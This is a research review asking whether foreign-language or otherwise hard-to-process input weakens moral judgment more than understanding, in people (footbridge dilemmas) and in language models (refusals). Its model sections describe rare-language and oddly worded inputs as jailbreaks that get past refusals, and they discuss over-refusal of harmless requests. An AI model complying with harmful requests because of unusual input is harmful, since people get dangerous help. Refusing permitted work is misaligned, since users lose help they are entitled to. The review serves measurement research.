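# Does harder-to-process input weaken moral judgment more than understanding? Evidence from people and language models

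## The question, its terms and how to measure the difference

Processing difficulty, which psychologists also call disfluency, is the effort needed to read or decode an input, apart from what the input says. A foreign language, faint print and unusual wording all increase it. Researchers in moral psychology and AI safety have separately come to similar suspicions that such input weakens moral response more than it weakens understanding.

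The psychologists' version of the question comes from experiments with moral dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing one man to his death would save five, and more people accepted the push when they read the story in a foreign language. The claim is that these readers still understand who dies and why, but give less weight to the wrongness of the act. The other version concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but some comply when the same request is written in a rare language or worded oddly. The claim here is that the unusual input stops the model from refusing but leaves it able to carry out the request.

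Both claims assert what psychologists call a differential deficit, a larger true loss in one ability than in another under the same condition. Evidence for one must include the loss in understanding as well as the drop in moral response, because someone who misses a third of a story will answer questions about it differently even if their morals haven't weakened.

### What makes an input harder

Difficulty of decoding, unfamiliarity and length are separate properties of a text, though one manipulation often changes all three. Blurred type is hard to decode even when every word is ordinary. Archaic legal English can be unfamiliar even when it is clearly printed, and a padded sentence may be long but easy to decode and familiar. Text in a half-learned language is usually at least hard to decode and unfamiliar.

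*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on how easy or hard thinking feels, makes a related distinction. Contrast, handwriting, fonts and a speaker's accent affect how fast a person identifies the words. Complexity, incoherence and missing background knowledge affect how fast the person understands the meaning. Distraction and lack of sleep slow down both. The review nonetheless treats these sources as producing much the same experience, with similar effects on judgment. Wänke and Undorf (2024) disagree in *The Divided Tribes of Fluency*. In their data, judgments of truth depended more on how easily people understood the meaning than on how easily they saw the words, and judgments of beauty showed the reverse. If they are right, a result with blurred print tells us rather little about foreign languages, and it seems safer to treat the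 kinds of difficulty separately until someone shows that they affect judgment in the same way.

The review also reports that people are more sensitive to a feeling of difficulty than to its source, so they often mistake a feeling caused by bad print for a reaction to what the print describes. Once they realise that the font caused the feeling, the effect on their judgment shrinks or disappears. Hard-to-read print could therefore change a moral verdict without affecting moral thinking, if people mistake unease about the page for unease about the act. That mechanism would presumably make verdicts harsher, the opposite of what the weakening hypothesis predicts.

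"Effort" is a loose term when applied to language models. Experimenters can control how rare a form of input is in ordinary text, how much conversion it takes to reach the plain meaning, and how long the input is. Length needs its own control because it can affect refusals even when there is nothing to decode. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached an empty white picture to requests that never mentioned a picture, and most of the models they tested became clearly more or less willing to refuse. They also tested neutral filler text in place of the picture. The filler barely affected three of the smaller Qwen3-VL models, but it made Gemma-3-12B refuse more readily, and by a larger margin than the picture did. If encoding or rewording requests also makes them much longer, researchers could mistake an effect of length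 for an effect of the new form.

### Choosing, condemning and refusing

"Moral response" covers behaviours that researchers measure in different ways. In sacrificial dilemmas, they ask respondents to choose between harming one person to save several and refusing to. In other studies, they describe a wrong, such as a theft or a broken promise, and ask how bad it was. These answers can change independently. A person may say that pushing someone off a footbridge to save several others is wrong and also that they would do it, and someone who becomes more accepting of harm for a greater good need not become more lenient about theft.

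A model's refusal to carry out a request is further from a moral judgment than either of these. It is an action a model may take for reasons that have little to do with whether anything is wrong. The clearest sign of this is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, often because the request contains alarming words.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found separate "directions" for harmfulness and refusal in models' internal activity. Directions are patterns of numbers that researchers can strengthen or suppress while a model runs. Strengthening the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's classification of the instruction as harmful or harmless. By their account, a model may internally classify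 an instruction as harmless and still refuse it.

A refusal is not a moral judgment, but it may depend on something like one, to a degree that seems to vary between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models. In two of them, refusal tracked harm specifically, although only one of those results rests on a causal test. In the third, refusal drew on moral content more broadly, and the results for the fourth were inconclusive. When a model refuses less often on harder-to-process input, the refusal rate alone cannot show whether the model has stopped detecting the harm or still detects it but does not refuse.

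Understanding needs a measure too. Studies of people usually use comprehension questions, while studies of models use task competence, meaning accuracy on ordinary questions or tasks put in the same difficult form.

### Where a model's refusals come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In pre-training, they run enormous quantities of text through the model, much of it from the internet, and the model learns general knowledge and how language works. The resulting base model has most of the finished product's skills but no settled habit of declining requests.

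Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward or penalise its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards are based on what human raters prefer, which is one way to make a model both helpful and less likely to do harm. In adversarial training, developers give the model hostile or unfamiliar inputs and train it to refuse those too. They may also put filters around the finished model to block harmful inputs or outputs.

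The hypothesis is plausible because a model's skills come from a far larger and more varied body of text than its refusals do, so there may be forms of input that the model can handle but that its safety training hardly touched. But skill is uneven too. The report lists weaker performance in languages with much less digital presence than English among the limits of current systems. Researchers call these low-resource languages because little text in them is available for training models. A model that answers a harmful request in such a language may also be worse at arithmetic in it, so the question is whether its refusals weakened more than its arithmetic.

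The filters complicate the measurement. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one set of harmless but risky-sounding prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself wrote a refusal to a further 6.2%. The filter accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal. An input that gets past a filter would lower such a system's overall refusal rate without any change in the model.

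A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually measure jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. This rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because a garbled or irrelevant reply is neither a refusal nor a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare attack success rates when they should not. One reason is that some methods allow more attempts than others. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%, so a method with many attempts will look stronger than a method with one.

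Their other main reason is judging error. A person or, more often, another model must judge whether each answer was harmful, and judges make mistakes at different rates on different material. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true success rate, 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge errs towards "harmless" on the first system's answers and towards "harmful" on the second's. They also point out that inputs that confuse a model may produce hallucinated replies, which judges wrongly count as successes. Odd or barely legible input could plausibly have this effect.

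### Why "more than" depends on the scale

Suppose that all of a model's responses are scored correctly. The model refuses 98% of harmful requests in plain English and 90% in a harder form, and its score on comprehension questions falls from 80% to 72%. Did refusal or comprehension fall further?

| Way of counting | Refusal, 98% to 90% | Comprehension, 80% to 72% | Larger loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
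| Percentage points lost | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| Share of the starting rate lost | 8.2% | 10% | Comprehension |
| Growth in failures | 5-fold (2% to 10%) | 1.4-fold (20% to 28%) | Refusal |
| Fall in the odds | 5.4-fold (49 to 9) | 1.6-fold (4 to 2.6) | Refusal |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 98% success rate gives odds of 98 to 2, or 49. All four rows are calculated correctly from the same data. Someone responsible for a public chatbot has good reason to prefer the third row, since they care about how many harmful answers get out, and that number has grown fivefold. But the hypothesis is about abilities, and the table does not show which row tracks those.

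This is an old problem in psychology. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, illustrated it with an imaginary memory experiment. People recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two learning conditions, and recall drops more steeply in one condition than in the other. Recall is only an indirect measure of the quality of the stored memory, and nobody knows the exact curve that links the two, so the steeper drop does not establish that forgetting was faster in that condition. Loftus drew four possible curves, all of which fit the same data. Under two of them, forgetting was faster in that condition. Under the third, the rates were equal, and under the fourth, forgetting was slower there.

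Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use an everyday example from Loftus to show that equal gains in speed can save unequal amounts of time. On a 100 km trip, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. From a questionnaire, a survey of textbooks and a review of published articles, they concluded that experimental psychologists were still mostly unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus raised it.

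Loftus showed that if all we know is that better memory means better recall, the only interactions that survive any change of scale are crossovers, where the order of two conditions depends on the level of the other variable. Refusal and comprehension are even harder to compare because they are measured by different tests, each with its own unknown curve relating the score to what it measures. Even if refusal started above comprehension and ended below it, that would not show that refusal had weakened more. A change in one and none in the other, or changes in opposite directions, would be convincing. If refusals fall while comprehension stays level, no change of scale can turn the level scores into a loss. This holds only if comprehension was not so close to 100% that a real loss could be hidden, and only if the study was large enough to detect one.

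Loren and Jean Chapman had given a related warning some years earlier, based on research on schizophrenia. Patients with schizophrenia do worse than other people on almost every kind of task, so investigators look for tasks on which they do especially badly. Chapman and Chapman (1973), in *Problems in the measurement of cognitive deficit*, argued that an artefact affected most of these studies. When a group has a general deficit, the more reliable of two tests (the one whose scores contain less random noise) will show the larger gap between that group and others. Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, later wrote that the tests that best reveal a general deficit also tend to have items of medium difficulty.

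The same loss of ability can lower scores by very different amounts, depending on the starting score. Suppose a difficult input lowers ability by half a standard deviation on every task, and ability is normally distributed. An average score of 50% would then fall 19 points to 31%, while an average score of 98% would fall only 4 points to 94%.

Whether this exaggerates or understates the moral effect depends on the study. If nearly everyone passes the comprehension check but readers split evenly on the dilemma, the comparison will exaggerate the moral effect. If a model starts out refusing 98% of harmful requests and answering 60% of quiz questions correctly, a comparison in percentage points will understate the effect on refusal. The *Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* ran into the same problem when it examined whether patients have more trouble with emotions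 in faces than with other features of faces. The extra impairment for emotion was 0.22 standard deviations in tasks where scores had room to rise and 0.06 in tasks where scores were close to the maximum, though the difference between those two figures fell just short of statistical significance.

The Chapmans proposed matching the two tests beforehand on reliability and the spread of item difficulty, using only healthy subjects. They thought the argument applied beyond schizophrenia, to many studies in which accuracy varies with the subjects or the conditions. A study of difficult input could do the same by matching the moral and comprehension tests on plain input before making the input harder to process.

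### Lost discrimination or a shifted threshold

Even a clear fall in refusals could mean either that the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which looks like weakened judgment, or just that it has become less willing to refuse requests of any kind.

Signal detection theory measures how well someone can tell signals from noise separately from how readily they say "yes". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain the theory in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each trial produces an internal value, such as how loud a tone seemed, and the person answers "yes" if that value exceeds a criterion. Saying yes to a signal is a hit, and saying yes to noise is a false alarm. Lowering the criterion increases both. In one of their examples, different instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they could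 tell the guilty from the innocent.

For refusals, harmful requests are the signals and refusing is the "yes". Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations: z of 50% is 0, and z of 95% is about 1.64. The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request. The second, c, is the threshold, and a higher c means fewer refusals all round.

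Now let refusals of harmful requests fall from 95% to 80% when the input becomes harder.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain input | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| Hard input, first case | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Hard input, second case | 80% | 1% | 3.17 | 0.74 |

In the first case, the model has lost half of its discrimination and its threshold has not moved. In the second, it has kept almost all of its discrimination but become more permissive. A study using only harmful requests would show the same 15-point fall in both cases.

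Thresholds do move by themselves. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, varied the standing instructions given to 13 models while holding the requests fixed. As the instructions became more explicit, c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, so the models refused more, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. (Ten of the models answered 850 requests each and the three commercial ones only about thirty, so the evidence on the strongest systems is thin.)

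The blank-image experiment is closer to this report's question because the picture changed the form of the input without adding content. Zhang and colleagues tested 22 model settings on 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests. The threshold clearly shifted in 17 settings, upwards in some and downwards in others. When the picture was added, one version of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, went from refusing 61.8% of harmful requests to 29.3%. Its refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 20.9% to 4.8%. The d′ calculated from these four rates is 1.11 without the picture and 1.12 with it, so the model separated the two kinds of request about as well as before. Testing only harmful requests would have made this change look like a collapse of safety judgment. However, d′ did fall in 8 of the 22 settings.

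The method assumes that the internal values follow two normal curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that this cannot be tested with yes-or-no data. If the assumption fails, a change in threshold alone will alter d′. Also, d′ computed from refusals describes behaviour, and Gupta and Tanwisuth say that it does not directly measure whether a model recognises harm. A model that recognises the harm in an encoded request and answers anyway would score as poorly as one that misses the harm.

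### What a fair test needs

Researchers should measure moral judgment and understanding on the same items. They should present each dilemma or request in a plain form and a harder one, and for each form record the moral response and check whether the person or model understood that text. If they instead measure refusals on one set of requests and comprehension on a general-knowledge quiz, a larger drop in refusals may only mean that the harder form affected the wording of the requests more than that of the quiz.

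Scores on both measures must also be able to fall, and by roughly the same amount if the comparison is to be in percentage points. Testing several levels of difficulty helps with this. *Windows to the soul*, a review of vision research on schizophrenia, recommends plotting performance against a property of the stimulus to get around the general-deficit problem. A study of faint print could plot both measures against contrast to see whether moral answers begin to change at a level where comprehension has not.

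Finally, the test needs controls in the same difficult form. For models, these are harmless requests. For people, they are stories in which the harm serves no greater good or in which no one is harmed. The controls must not be too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that the models it screened consistently refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a standard over-refusal test, compared with 15% to 45% in the newer FalseReject. XSTest would still show whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests at random, but it would hardly show whether a model had become more permissive, because a refusal rate of 1% can hardly fall.

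## The footbridge dilemma in a foreign language

Most of the human evidence comes from two stories about a runaway train. In the footbridge dilemma, the train will kill five people unless the reader stops it by pushing a heavy man off a bridge onto the track. In the switch dilemma, the reader can divert the train onto a side track, where it will kill one man instead. In both stories the reader can sacrifice one person to save five, yet most people would divert the train and few would push the man. Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one person utilitarian and the choice not to do so deontological, whatever the person's reasons. They call a dilemma personal if the reader must harm someone by direct force, as in the footbridge dilemma, and impersonal if not, as in the switch dilemma.

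### The first experiments

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave the footbridge dilemma to 317 people in four countries. All had learned a foreign language relatively late, at age 14 on average. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read the dilemma in that language or their native one.

| Native language | Foreign language | People | Would push, native | Would push, foreign |
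| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean | English | 80 | 0% | 7.5% |
| English | Spanish | 112 | 28% | 44% |
| English | French | 107 | 20% | 33% |
| Spanish or English | Hebrew | 18 | 10% | 75% |
| All groups | | 317 | 20% | 33% |

The Hebrew group is far too small to trust, but without it the overall figures are still 21% and 31%.

In a larger experiment, 725 students read both dilemmas. Some were native Spanish speakers with English as their foreign language, and the rest were native English speakers with Spanish as theirs. Overall, 18% said they would push the man when the dilemma was in their native language, compared with 44% when it was in their foreign language. The difference appeared among both Spanish speakers (19% in Spanish, 47% in English) and English speakers (18% in English, 40% in Spanish), so Spanish or English culture is very unlikely to be the cause. This greater acceptance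 of sacrificial harm in a foreign language is called the moral foreign-language effect.

People who barely understand a story may guess, which moves the share who say yes towards 50%. The switch dilemma can test for this because most people accept the sacrifice there, so guessing should lower acceptance. But acceptance was almost the same in the native language (81%) and the foreign one (80%). For guessing alone to raise acceptance of pushing from 18% to 44%, about four in five of the foreign-language readers would have had to answer at random, and acceptance of the switch would have dropped to roughly 56%.

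That rules out blind guessing, but someone who follows the switch story may still miss a key word in the footbridge story. In the larger experiment, Costa and colleagues relied mainly on people's own ratings of their understanding and excluded anyone who rated it below 50%. They also gave some of the students three short logic puzzles, and 60% of those working in the foreign language solved at least one, compared with 47% of those working in their native language. Poor readers would be unlikely to do that well, but the puzzles were different texts from the dilemmas.

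### Changing the story and the question

*Our Moral Choices Are Foreign to Us* (Corey, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2017) reported nine further experiments on students in Spain, with around 100 people per language in each condition. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2014 experiments, so this is not an independent replication, but it does show which features of the task matter. The figures are the shares of participants who chose to sacrifice one person.

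| Version of the dilemma | In Spanish (native) | In English (foreign) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard footbridge dilemma | 19% | 43% |
| Shoot one hostage so that five go free | 39% | 54% |
| Footbridge, after reading the switch dilemma in the other language | 29% | 47% |
| Footbridge, with five Spanish people on the track | 15% | 27% |
| Footbridge, with five Americans on the track | 19% | 36% |
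| Press a button that drops the man onto the track | 55% | 67% |
| Footbridge, asking "Would you let five people die?" | 41% | 60% |
| Footbridge, asking "Would you let five people die by not pushing him?" | 38% | 41% |

The differences are statistically significant in every row except the button version and the last row, so the effect does not come from the mental work of switching languages or from readers imagining different victims in different languages. A habit of saying "yes" in a foreign language can't explain it either, because a person who would sacrifice the man answers "no" to "Would you let five people die?"

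In the last row the effect has almost gone, but it is not clear which group changed. People reading in Spanish went from 19% in the standard version to 38%, while people reading in English went from 60% in the version that mentions only the five deaths to 41%. Corey and colleagues suggest that foreign-language readers normally think more about the outcome than about what they must do to reach it, and that a question naming both removes the difference. Whatever the reason, a few extra words in the question made the answers in the two languages similar, although the story was just as hard to read. If reading in a foreign language weakened the objection to killing in general, the difference should have remained.

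In the exact repeat of the footbridge experiment, readers of the English version also took a vocabulary test, translating ten key words and phrases from the dilemmas, such as "towards", "heavy weight" and "push". Of those with lower scores, 56% would push the man, compared with 33% of those with higher scores and 19% of native-language readers. The difference between the higher scorers and the native-language readers fell just short of significance. This suggests that much of the effect came from people who knew fewer of the words in the story, but splitting readers into two groups may exaggerate the importance of vocabulary. When the researchers used the whole range of scores, vocabulary did not reliably predict choices.

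### Less emotion or less access to norms

Costa and colleagues explained their result with the dual-process theory of moral judgment. On this theory, a quick emotional reaction makes people reluctant to push the man, and slower, more effortful thinking about consequences can override it. Processing difficulty alone should work against the effect, since earlier studies had found that mental load and stress make people less utilitarian. Costa and colleagues proposed that a foreign language also dampens emotion, and that this matters more than the extra load. People sweat less, for instance, when they read emotional phrases in a foreign language.

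Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, tested the emotional explanation directly. They first repeated the basic experiment with 105 Italian students. Pushing the man was approved by 12.8% of those who read the dilemma in Italian and 40% of those who read it in English or German. The students did not seem to be guessing. They also answered a harmless question about whether to travel by bus or train, which most people answer the same way, and 87% gave the usual answer in Italian and 92% in the foreign languages. The switch dilemma could not be used to check for guessing because the students who read it in Italian split almost evenly (54% approved).

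Next, 152 Chinese students read the dilemmas in Chinese or English and rated how upset, worried and sad each story made them. Approval of the push was 9.7% in Chinese and 22.2% in English. Average distress was lower in English, at 4.88 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.38 in Chinese. The difference in distress was about the same in both dilemmas, even though choices in the switch dilemma hardly differed between languages (56.5% and 56.7%). The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, and found no sign that language affected judgments of the push through distress.

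This is good evidence against the idea that general emotional numbing causes the effect, but weaker evidence against a more specific loss of aversion to pushing someone. The questions were about the whole scenario, in which five other people are also in danger, and students reported more distress over the switch dilemma than over the footbridge dilemma. If the ratings did not reflect any special aversion to the push, a drop in that aversion could easily have gone undetected.

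*The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) describes work by Michele Miozzo and colleagues on people who speak both Italian and a regional language such as Venetian. These speakers gave more utilitarian answers in the regional language, even though they learn it in infancy, speak it about as well as Italian and react to it with equally intense emotion. Reduced emotion does not explain this, and neither does processing difficulty, if speakers are equally proficient in both languages. Where and how people use a language may matter more.

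Geipel and colleagues offered another explanation after testing more dilemmas. As Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021) note in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?*, the effect appeared in a mild, impersonal story about a lost wallet but not in a highly emotional one about a crying baby, the reverse of what the emotional account predicts. Geipel and colleagues concluded that language matters when an action breaks a social or moral norm. They proposed that a foreign language makes norms harder to access because people learn most norms in childhood, in their native language. Of the explanations, this is the closest to the weakening hypothesis because, on this account, the reader still understands the story but gives less weight to the rule against the act.

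The same three researchers published a separate paper in 2015 on how people condemn wrongs. It is more relevant to refusals by language models than the footbridge work is, because a person condemning an act does not have to weigh one life against five. According to Hu and colleagues, participants judged acts such as consensual incest less severely, and with much less confidence, when they read about them in a foreign language. If this is right, a preference for saving more lives cannot fully explain the foreign-language effect. But the low confidence suggests a less interesting explanation, which is that people who are unsure may avoid the ends of a rating scale. That alone would make serious wrongs look milder.

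The condemnation experiments were also small. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists 48 to 78 participants for each, and four of the five effects it gives are between 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations. Albert Costa's group later ran two much larger experiments, with 708 and 667 participants, on how people weigh intentions and outcomes when they judge an action, and found effects of 0.04 and 0.01. These were not exact repeats, since the stories and the purpose differed. But across all the everyday moral judgments in their review, Zhu and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.28. People may therefore condemn wrongdoing less harshly in a foreign language, but this is far from established.

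### What the meta-analyses found

Zhu and colleagues' meta-analysis combines results from 46 independent samples, with 9,672 people in total, into one estimate. The effect size, g, is the difference between the two language groups in standard deviations.

| Kind of judgment | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal dilemmas | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| Impersonal dilemmas | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
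| Everyday moral judgments | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

Overall, g was 0.23. If 20% of people would sacrifice someone in a personal dilemma presented in their native language, an effect of 0.32 means that about 31% would do so in the foreign language (confidence interval roughly 27% to 35%). This increase is much smaller than the one in the best-known experiment, from 18% to 44%.

The abstract of the meta-analysis reports no effect in impersonal dilemmas, but the interval in the table excludes zero. The answer format seems to explain the discrepancy. Studies with yes-or-no answers gave an effect of 0.05, not distinguishable from zero, while studies with rating scales gave 0.27. Using a foreign language may slightly shift how acceptable people find an impersonal sacrifice while rarely changing what they would choose.

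The pooled figures may give too much weight to the unusually strong result from 2014, because they include its 725 students twice, once as a whole and again as two separate language groups. They also leave out at least one null result, from a 2019 study by Michał Białek and colleagues that used the CNI model, a statistical method for separating the reasons behind people's judgments.

In *Not all bilinguals are the same*, Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022) also pooled studies with yes-or-no answers and confirmed the effect in personal dilemmas. Hu and colleagues cite an odds ratio of 1.64 from this work, which would raise the share of utilitarian choices from 20% in a native language to about 29% in a foreign one. Stankovic and colleagues also found that people who rated their foreign-language reading more highly were less likely to make the utilitarian choice, which made their answers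 closer to those of people reading in their native language.

If difficulty caused the effect, it should be larger in people who are less proficient in the foreign language, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the 2014 experiment with 725 students, the effect was 32 points among people who rated their proficiency below average and 20 points among the others. Geipel and colleagues reported a correlation in the same direction, but they had given everyone in the native-language group the maximum proficiency score, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between the languages. A 2021 meta-analysis by Circi and colleagues, which Nadarevic and colleagues discuss, found no link with proficiency, but it found a larger effect for dissimilar languages, such as English and Spanish (0.30), than for similar ones, such as English and German (0.06). Even a solid link with proficiency wouldn't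 show whether difficulty or misunderstanding causes the effect, because weak readers find the text harder and also misunderstand more of it.

The other worry is publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results and leave null ones unpublished. Meta-analyses of published work share this bias. Egger's test, a standard check for whether small studies report suspiciously large effects, was not significant across 91 experiments on moral dilemmas and risky decisions. But the least precise experiments in that set reported the largest effects, and none of them found no effect or a reversed one, which is odd if their errors were random.

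### The null results

Nadarevic and colleagues ran two experiments on native German speakers with English as a foreign language. They preregistered both, meaning that they published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. In the first, 64 people each judged 32 dilemmas (eight stories in four versions each). The effect did not appear in the eight standard versions, either together or individually. On the footbridge dilemma, 17% approved of the push in German and 4% in English, a difference that was not significant and was in the opposite direction from the effect. Participants reading in English answered 13.1 of 16 questions about the stories correctly, compared with 13.7 for those reading in German, so poor comprehension does not explain the result.

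Judging 32 dilemmas is tiring, and people may stop reacting emotionally after the first few, so the second experiment gave each of its 505 participants only four. The 124 who read the standard versions again showed no significant effect of language overall. Approval in the footbridge dilemma was 19% in German and 24% in English. The effect appeared only in a dilemma about torturing a kidnapper to find missing children, where approval was 54% in German and 72% in English, and it was barely significant.

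If the 124 people were split roughly evenly between the languages, the margin of error on the five-point difference runs from about −10 to +20 points. The 26-point effect found in 2014 therefore looks unlikely, but a 10-point effect is consistent with the result. German and English are also similar languages, which would make a null result less surprising according to the analysis by Circi and colleagues. However, Nadarevic and colleagues point out that nobody has explained why similarity should matter if proficiency does not.

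Hu and colleagues published a registered report, which means the journal reviewed and accepted the design before the researchers had any results. This removes the incentive to find an effect. In their first study, 150 English speakers in the United States, all fluent in Spanish, read 24 dilemmas, half of them personal, in either English or Spanish. For each dilemma, they gave a quick first answer and rated how right it felt, then reread the dilemma and took as long as they liked to give a final answer.

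Participants made much the same choices in Spanish as in English. Reading in Spanish multiplied the odds of a utilitarian answer by an estimated 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.38), and the effect of language did not differ reliably between personal and impersonal dilemmas. The interval excludes 1.64, the odds ratio the researchers had used to set their sample size. But participants took longer over their first answers in Spanish and rated their confidence in them about 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale. They then spent an average of 16.6 seconds reconsidering, compared with 9.0 in English, and their odds of reversing their answer were more than twice as high.

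These measures show that the foreign language did make the task harder. If participants had read both languages with equal ease, finding no change in their choices would not be very informative. They were slower and less certain in the foreign language, but still about as willing to sacrifice someone. The second study, with 121 people and a different set of dilemmas, again found slower first answers (32 seconds versus 20) and no shift in moral inclinations, but the language did not significantly affect how right the first answer felt or how often people changed it. The researchers estimated moral inclinations by process dissociation, which measures harm avoidance separately from concern for outcomes.

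On average, participants in the registered report had started learning Spanish before the age of seven, and they rated their proficiency at about 5.5 out of 7. Those in the first footbridge experiment had started at 14 and rated their reading at 3.1 out of 5. Participants in the registered report also had to pass a comprehension question in their assigned language before they could begin. This was sensible, but it probably removed the weakest Spanish readers, and the report's first study ended up with 91 people reading in English and only 59 in Spanish. The null result therefore applies best to fluent speakers and is weaker evidence about people who struggle with every sentence.

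Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the moral foreign language effect*, tested Chinese speakers with English as the foreign language, which is very different from Chinese. They pretested 14 sacrificial dilemmas to make sure that all were upsetting and posed a real conflict. Across 255 people, 57.1% of answers were utilitarian in English and 55.3% in Chinese, a difference well within chance. Distress did not change the effect of language. Participants were more willing to sacrifice a victim who was already badly injured or ill, so the task could detect a change in judgment. However, the researchers excluded people whose share of deontological answers was extreme, which is risky when those answers are the outcome of interest.

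Hu and colleagues list many other studies with null, mixed or reversed results, and suspect that publication bias has made the effect look more robust than it is. They seem to be right, at least about sacrificial dilemmas in general. But the null studies differ from the early ones in design as well as rigour. Most gave each person many dilemmas, at most one of which was the footbridge story. A 2016 study by Chan and colleagues used 39 dilemmas in Chinese and English and, according to Nadarevic and colleagues, found the effect only in the footbridge dilemma.

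### How large the effect can still be

A shift of about 10 percentage points on the footbridge dilemma is still plausible among people who learned the language late. The meta-analyses suggest roughly that much, and the direct null results are too imprecise to exclude it. The best-known experiment found a shift of 26 points, which is probably an overestimate. Reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 people in each language, and none of the null studies tested that many on the footbridge dilemma. A preregistered experiment of that size, with one dilemma per person and late learners of a dissimilar language, would settle more than another meta-analysis of the existing studies.

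The effect is smaller for sacrificial dilemmas in general, and may be zero. Hou and colleagues found a difference of under 2 points, and a rough calculation from their test result puts the upper limit at about 7. The best guess is also close to zero for the condemnation of ordinary wrongs, the judgment most like a model's refusal, because the striking results came from small experiments and the large ones found almost nothing.

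## Foreign-language dilemmas when comprehension is measured too

When someone reading in a foreign language agrees to push the man off the footbridge, the answer alone does not show what has changed. The reader may feel less bound by the rule against killing, or may care more about the five lives, perhaps because slow reading makes them think harder. Or both concerns may have weakened, with concern for the rule weakening more. Caring more about the five would not be a loss of moral judgment, and a weakening of both concerns could come from poor comprehension of the story as easily as from indifference.

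An ordinary sacrificial dilemma cannot separate these possibilities, because following the rule always means giving up the better outcome, but two statistical methods can separate them at least partly.

### Process dissociation and the CNI model

In process dissociation, people see two versions of each dilemma. In one pair, a police officer has caught a bomber and can torture him to find his remaining bombs. In the "incongruent" version, the bombs could injure many people, so the rule against torture conflicts with the better outcome. In the "congruent" version, the bombs would only splatter paint, so the rule and the outcome both count against torture.

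Conway and Gawronski, who adapted the method to moral dilemmas in 2013, modelled the answers in two steps. With probability U, the reader goes by outcomes, and so rejects harm in the congruent version and accepts it in the incongruent one. If outcomes don't settle the matter, the reader rejects harm in both versions with probability D and otherwise accepts it in both. This gives

rejections in congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U) × D

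rejections in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D. U measures outcome maximising and D measures harm avoidance, whatever the person's reasons. Some invented figures show what the congruent versions add.

| | Harm accepted, incongruent | Harm rejected, congruent | U | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native language | 51% | 79% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
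| Foreign: less harm avoidance | 58% | 72% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Foreign: more outcome maximising | 58% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Foreign: less of both | 58% | 62% | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Foreign: less of both, cancelling out | 51% | 69% | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Three of the foreign-language rows show the same 7-point rise in accepted harm and can be distinguished only by their results on the congruent dilemmas. In the last row, both concerns have weakened but acceptance is unchanged, so a conventional study would report a null result.

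Guessing is a problem for this method. If the native-language readers in the table started guessing on one dilemma in five, they would still accept harm 51% of the time, but U would fall from 0.30 to 0.24 and D from 0.70 to 0.65. They would seem to have become less moral on both measures, when they had only failed to understand some of the stories.

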